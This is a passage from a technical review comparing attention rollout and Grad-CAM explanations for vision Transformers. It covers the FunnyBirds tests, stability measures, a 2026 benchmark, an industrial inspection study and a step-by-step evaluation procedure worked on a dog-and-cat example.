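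Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) included a ViT in *FunnyBirds*. They drew 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they generated the images, they could redraw any bird without its beak instead of painting a grey square over it. They removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images, so the model was also trained on birds without beaks. If the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species counted as correct.

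The single-deletion test removes one part at a time and records how far the logit falls. It then compares the ranking of the parts by these drops with their ranking by attribution score. A result of 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

A second measure, target sensitivity, tests whether a map depends on the class. For each bird, it uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, for example the beak and tail for the first and the wings and feet for the second. The map for the first species should score the beak and tail higher than the map for the second does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. Random maps would average 0.5. Hesse and colleagues used only images on which removing the parts showed that the model itself distinguished the two species this way.

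The last column shows how many of the truly unimportant parts and background objects the map also treated as unimportant.

| Model and method | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Unimportant parts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, rollout | 0.76 | entered as 0 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16, Chefer's original method | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
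| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM's target sensitivity is at chance level on the ViT, compared with 0.93 on VGG16. This is some of the clearest evidence that Grad-CAM can ignore the class on a Transformer. The result applies to one adaptation of Grad-CAM. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer's paper for it, so it is probably the version based on the class token's last-layer attention.

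Rollout had the highest single-deletion score in the table, but its lead over Chefer's method is too small to matter. When Hesse and colleagues trained the ViT a second time, the single-deletion scores of two other methods moved by 0.02 and 0.03. Rollout can do well on this test because each image has one bird and the test uses only that bird's true species.

Rollout's target sensitivity is set to zero by convention, which is harsh because random maps would get 0.5. The zero lowers rollout's overall score to 0.52, below Grad-CAM's 0.66. With 0.5 instead, rollout would score 0.69, above Grad-CAM. The separate measures are therefore a better basis for choosing between the two methods than the overall score.

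Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but kept the simpler images because the models learned to ignore the additions and the results hardly changed. This limits how far the results apply to photographs. Removing background objects had almost no effect on the ViT's logits, so the benchmark can't test whether a map would reveal a model's reliance on background, such as the water around a boat. Single deletion and target sensitivity also count only the attribution inside the bird's parts, so a bright spot on empty background doesn't lower either score. Hesse and colleagues recommend adding tests on natural images.

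### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut can be planted in photographs too. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, and the positions of the two photographs varied. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. In the examples they show, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the original pretrained one.

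A test with a planted feature also needs a control model, trained on data where the feature does not predict the class. Clark and colleagues' watermark attracted attribution even when it had no connection with the class in training. A map that highlights a planted feature is therefore convincing only if the feature receives much less attribution in the control model. Removing the feature from the image should confirm that the first model depends on it and the control does not.

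Schinagl and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which learned to associate a white circle with sunglasses, would suit such a test, but they used it to study their own trained explainer, not to compare rollout with Grad-CAM. Rollout might well highlight the circle, because fine-tuning the whole model can direct attention to it. But training only a new head on images with the circle could teach the classifier the shortcut without changing the rollout maps. People often adapt a pretrained ViT this way, and rollout can then miss a shortcut that the new head has learned.

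### Photographs with missing patches

Because we can't redraw an ordinary photograph to remove a dog's ear, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) deletes patches instead, using ImageNet models trained to handle the gaps. Its in-domain single-deletion score compares each patch's attribution with the effect of removing that patch. If the gaps in training are random, their positions can't reveal the class, as they can when a model is retrained on images damaged according to a map.

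In a comparison of 23 attribution methods, integrated gradients could outperform CAM-based methods and methods that search by removing parts of the image. Models designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones. The sign of the scores mattered more than earlier researchers had assumed. This should put rollout and ordinary Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, since neither can give a patch a negative score.

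These results apply more directly to photographs than those from *FunnyBirds*, but the model trained to handle missing patches may not use the same evidence as the original, because it may learn to rely on several patches instead of one. Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence, and a map that ignores the class can still score well on photographs with one main object.

### Stability under small changes

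Robustness measures leave the model alone and change the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For a map M of an image x, Max-Sensitivity, the measure on which Grad-CAM++ did so badly on ViT-B/16, is

max ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖, over all small changes δ

The bars denote the length of the difference between the two maps. In practice, programs test a few random changes and keep the largest difference. Nishankar and colleagues tested three per image, so their values are lower bounds.

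A constant map has a Max-Sensitivity of exactly zero, and so does a bright blob fixed at the centre of the image, which would also do well in many pointing games. Stability alone is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Randomisation tests have the opposite weakness, because fresh noise does well on them even though its Max-Sensitivity would be very high. Using both kinds of test rules out constant maps and pure noise, but not class-agnostic maps. Rollout, for example, changes when one randomises the whole model, and it was the most stable of Nishankar and colleagues' thirteen methods on ViT-B/16.

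An unstable map can also be correct. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs, 1.00 and 0.99, its gradient map is (1, 0), because only the first input affects the output. If the second input rises to 1.01, the map becomes (0, 1). The output has changed by only 0.01 and the map has reversed, but both maps correctly show which input the model was using. Hesse and colleagues left stability out of *FunnyBirds* partly because they believe an explanation's stability usually depends strongly on the model's stability.

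## How far the measures agree and how to run a comparison

Measures of attribution maps often rank the same methods differently, so the choice of measure can determine whether rollout or Grad-CAM looks better. One example is the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026, which covered 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained models: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the plain ViT-B/16 and six newer Transformer-type models. They used each method to explain the predicted class on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. The scores covered faithfulness, localization, stability, how concentrated each map was, and computing time.

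### Thirteen methods on eight models

Rollout needs a class token, so ViT-B/16 is the only model on which the benchmark compares it with Grad-CAM. The table also includes AttnLRP, RISE and SmoothGrad. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model still gives the class. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Sparseness is near 0 for a flat map and near 1 when a few pixels hold almost all of the score.

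| Method on ViT-B/16 | Peak inside object box | Share of score on object outline | Max-Sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | not computed | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 | 0.706 |
| RISE | 0.73 | not computed | 0.186 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 | 0.406 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not computed | 0.926 | 0.692 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 | | |

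Rollout had the most stable maps of all 13 methods, but its peak fell inside the object's box only slightly more often than a random point would. Its stability may come largely from how flat its maps are, since the three methods with the flattest maps on this model (RISE, rollout and SmoothGrad) were also the three most stable.

Grad-CAM's peak was inside the box for 93 percent of the images, but only 56 percent of its total score was on the object, which is still three times chance. The gap was wider on Swin-B, where every peak was inside the box and 51 percent of the score was on the object. On five of the eight models, VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, had at least as much of its score on the object as Grad-CAM.

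On ViT-B/16, the ranking of the 13 methods by their peaks had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their ranking by stability. The ranking by peaks also changed from model to model. The average correlation between two models was 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on ResNet-50, but on EfficientViT-B2 its peak fell inside the box for just 55 percent of the images, less often than a random point.

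Computing time hardly matters when choosing between rollout and Grad-CAM. Rollout took 41 milliseconds per map and Grad-CAM took 26.5, while occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, took 11 seconds.

### A faithfulness measure that found nothing

Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each model and checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. They found no significant difference between the methods on faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57), but they did find one on peaks, stability and sparseness (p < 0.001 for each, even after a correction for running five tests). The test requires a result for every method on every model, so they left out rollout and AttnLRP, which means these p-values don't compare rollout with Grad-CAM.

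The settings probably explain much of the null result. For each image, the measure removed 20 sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the image. Removing so few pixels barely changes the output, so there is little change to correlate. A correlation between 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23, and the scores of single images varied by almost exactly that much.

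*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, reports the same noise in all 118 combinations of method and model. It attributes the noise to modern models being robust to masking. Repeating the test with much larger sets of pixels would show whether the models or the settings cause the noise.

*HiLRP* instead compares maps with sampled Shapley values, which average each region's effect on the output as regions are added in many random orders. On Swin-T, the rank correlation with these values was 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for plain gradients, each with a margin of about 0.06. This measure can therefore distinguish between methods, but the comparison didn't include a plain ViT or rollout.

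### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark included maps only for the predicted class, so it has no class-swap test. It also took absolute values of all scores. This doesn't affect rollout or Grad-CAM, whose scores are never negative, but it may put AttnLRP and the gradient methods at a disadvantage. All results come from one random seed. With only eight models, the follow-up comparisons could confirm a difference between two methods only if their average ranks, out of eleven, differed by at least 5.34.

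The sample may also be smaller than 1,000 images for some models. *HiLRP* reprints most of the peak scores but reports a sample of 100 images for its full grid. In the August table, 53 of the 55 peak scores for PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs end in an even digit, such as 0.62 or 0.88. With 1,000 images, about half should end in an odd digit, whereas a sample of 50 can produce only even ones. The scores for ViT-B/16 don't show this pattern, but the sample size matters there too, because rollout's lead of 0.03 over a random point is about two standard errors with 1,000 images and less than one with 100.

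*HiLRP* adds results for DeiT-B, another plain vision Transformer. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box for 90 percent of the images and rollout's for 48 percent, which is below the chance level. Bright background patches could explain rollout's low score.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Chefer and colleagues found rollout clearly better than Grad-CAM on ViT-Base, both in pixel-removal tests and in overlap with the object. Their version of Grad-CAM has only the 12 attention heads as channels, so averaging the gradients can easily erase the differences between patches. Nishankar and colleagues used a version with 768 channels, based on normalised tokens.

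The measures also differ. A single bright background patch can make a rollout map fail the pointing game while its average precision stays high, as in the sky example earlier. Rollout seems to behave similarly on real photographs. Its average precision was 84.8 percent in Chefer and colleagues' test, but its peaks in the benchmark were hardly better than random. The choice of measure alone may therefore explain why rollout did well in one study and badly in the other.

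It is less likely to explain Grad-CAM's results, because Grad-CAM's average precision in the earlier study was only 71.6 percent, so it ranked the pixels poorly throughout the map. The difference in features is a more plausible cause. The images differ too, and the large boxes in the benchmark make it easy for a compact map to score a hit. Neither study ran both versions of Grad-CAM on the same images, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributed.

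The studies also disagree about faithfulness. The benchmark's second faithfulness measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes groups of pixels and correlates each group's score with the drop in the output. On ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest value of all 13 methods, −0.120, compared with 0.013 for Grad-CAM. In Chefer and colleagues' removal test, rollout was far ahead of Grad-CAM. The benchmark's result is weak evidence against this, because the differences between methods across models on this measure were not significant after correction (p = 0.055).

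The benchmark doesn't contradict the evidence that Grad-CAM can ignore the class. Hesse and colleagues' chance-level result on artificial birds probably came from the version that uses attention weights. The token version finds the main object well, but the benchmark tests only maps for the predicted class, so it can't show whether the method would highlight a second object when given that object's class.

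### Rollout and Grad-CAM in industrial inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares the two methods mainly on maps of semiconductor wafers, a very different kind of image in which each pixel shows whether a chip passed or failed. The classifier must recognise the pattern of defects. The paper uses rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer, and Grad-CAM for three other models. It then repeats the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of good and defective industrial products.

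The first three columns of the table show deletion areas, where lower is better. The last column shows the IoU between the map and the outlined defect.

| Model and method | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, blurred fill | Products, zero fill | Products, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
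| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

Rollout's large lead on the wafers disappeared when deleted pixels were blurred instead of set to zero. Zero is a sensible fill for wafers because it is the value of the empty background, while blurring may leave part of a defect visible. On the product photographs, rollout had the best IoU but the worst deletion area, so its maps overlapped most with the defects but were the worst at ranking pixels by how much ViT-Tiny relied on them.

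The table compares methods on different models, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Controls on the wafer ViT are more informative. With zero fill, the deletion area was 0.480 for a random order of pixels, 0.367 for the class token's attention in the last layer, 0.221 for rollout in the matching training run, and 0.093 for RISE. Combining the layers therefore helped considerably on this model, but RISE, which directly tests the effect of hiding pixels, did much better.

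Grad-CAM on the same ViT scored 0.492, no better than the random order. The paper interprets this as evidence that ViTs should be explained with rollout. However, one of its figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this model, which the paper describes as expected for a network without convolutions. If the tested maps were also blank, 0.492 is the score of an arbitrary pixel order and shows only that Grad-CAM was configured incorrectly.

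The paper recommends Grad-CAM for models with a final spatial feature map, including Swin, and rollout for ViTs with a class token. The Grad-CAM recommendation is reasonable given how the method works. The rollout recommendation needs a qualification because the removal tests used only the predicted class, so returning the same map for every class could not lower rollout's score.

### How widely the measures disagree

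Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to measures used to evaluate attribution maps. They found that the measures could be statistically unreliable and that the results changed significantly depending on how the measures were calculated. Rankings of attribution methods based on these measures can therefore be untrustworthy.

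*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 measures on convolutional networks. No two faithfulness measures correlated significantly across all the models and datasets. Measures of different properties, such as faithfulness and stability, didn't correlate significantly either, which is less surprising.

Disagreement between measures of the same property is more troubling. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 methods with 20 measures on several kinds of data, using models that included a vision Transformer. The study checked whether measures of the same property agreed on each method's rank more than random rankings would. On images, they did so in only about 27 percent of cases for four methods, including Score-CAM and input times gradient, but in a large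 majority of cases for some others. The risk of choosing a misleading measure therefore depends on the method.

Measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues' three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly, yet all three gave Grad-CAM and attention maps higher complexity scores than maps of scattered pixels. Each measure treats pixels individually, so a compact region counts as many separate pixels.

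*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. But adding measures doesn't help if they share a weakness. For example, removal tests that score only the predicted class would not reveal rollout's main fault, which is that it produces the same map for every class.

### A procedure for comparing methods

A useful comparison needs a few tests whose weaknesses differ, and controls that show what a poor map would score.

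1. State the question. "Which patches raised the 'dog' logit?" calls for a class-specific map. "Which patches did the class token draw on?" does not, so rollout is a candidate for the second question but not for the first.

2. Fix the configuration before looking at the results. For Grad-CAM on a ViT, this means the layer, the features, the source of the gradients and the way of combining channels or heads. Wall and colleagues also ask papers to report how they handle the class token and rebuild the patch grid. Fix the target class too, and whether the map explains its logit or its probability. If some settings need tuning, use separate images for it, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, did for convolutional networks. Check that the gradients at the patches aren't all zero.

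3. Include three baselines: a random map, a bright blob in the centre of the image, and a class-agnostic map. In *HiLRP*, a centred blob that used neither the image nor the model had the best average precision and IoU of all the maps. The class-agnostic baseline can be rollout or the average of a method's own maps for all the classes in the image. A method that can't beat its own average gains nothing from knowing the class.

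4. Use images with at least two labelled objects that don't overlap, and swap the target class. The model should give both classes a high logit. The VOC and COCO scenes that Su and Luo used are suitable. Score every map on its own class and, as a control, on the other one.

5. Combine a removal test, a location test and a randomisation test. Run the removal test in both orders and with at least two fills. For the location test, the share of the score on the object's outline is more informative than a peak inside a box. The randomisation test should include a run that changes only the classifier head. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps built only from a network's activations barely changed in such a test, because the activations don't depend on the head.

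6. Report the spread and significance of the results. Compare methods image by image, and give a confidence interval for the average difference. Keep the measures separate, and state how much a method's rank varies between them, as Klein and colleagues do with the standard deviation of the ranks.

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of images. Combining maps from several layers raised the pointing score of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest. A comparison of rollout with Grad-CAM should therefore also report results by object size, especially since a ViT's maps have only one score per patch.

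When a claim is about an architecture, the number of trained models matters as much as the number of images. The industrial audit has narrow confidence intervals based on 594 wafer maps per architecture, but it used only three trained copies of each model. The intervals don't show how much the result would vary with more trained copies, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### The procedure on one image

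The photograph with one dog patch and one cat patch is enough to show what each step can detect. The goal is to find which patch supports each logit. The comparison includes rollout and Grad-CAM on the class token's last-layer attention, with the same gradients in both heads, and a map that multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient and sets negative totals to zero.

Suppose that removing a patch removes exactly its contribution to each logit. With the earlier weights and gradients, the dog patch adds 0.8 to "dog" and subtracts 0.48 from "cat", and the cat patch does the same with the classes swapped. Each logit is therefore 0.32 when both patches are visible.

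Removing the dog patch first takes the "dog" logit from 0.32 to −0.48 and then to 0, so the area under the curve is −0.16. Removing the cat patch first takes it from 0.32 to 0.8 and then to 0, for an area of 0.48. A map's score is the area when its lower-ranked patch is removed first minus the area when its higher-ranked patch is removed first. A map for "dog" therefore scores 0.48 − (−0.16) = 0.64 if it ranks the dog patch higher and −0.64 if it ranks the cat patch higher.

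| | Rollout | Grad-CAM with averaged gradients | Gradient kept at each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "dog" (dog, cat) | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.8, 0 |
| Map for "cat" (dog, cat) | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0, 0.8 |
| Removal score, "dog" | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Removal score, "cat" | −0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Share of score on the dog, "dog" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of score on the cat, "cat" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
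| Maps after swapping the two classes in the head | unchanged | unchanged | trade places |

A random map would average 0 on removal and 0.50 on location. Grad-CAM's removal scores are also averages, because its two patches are tied and their removal order is arbitrary.

If we test only "dog", rollout gets the same removal score as the class-specific map, and its peak is on the dog. But when we swap the class to "cat" in step 4, rollout's removal score is −0.64, so its average over both classes is no better than a random map's.

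The random baseline from step 3 is enough to expose the badly configured Grad-CAM here, because the Grad-CAM map scores no better than random even for "dog". In a real photograph, which also has background, this Grad-CAM might rank both animals above the grass. It would then beat the random and centred baselines, and only the class swap and the class-agnostic baseline would reveal the fault. A Grad-CAM map taken from the output of the last layer would fail earlier, at the gradient check in step 2.

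Swapping the two classes in the classifier head leaves both faulty maps unchanged, so this test doesn't show where each method loses the class information. Grad-CAM's gradients still differ between the classes before averaging, so inspecting them shows that the loss happens in the averaging step. Using each patch's own gradient instead of the average corrects the Grad-CAM map, as the last column shows, but rollout has no equivalent setting to change.
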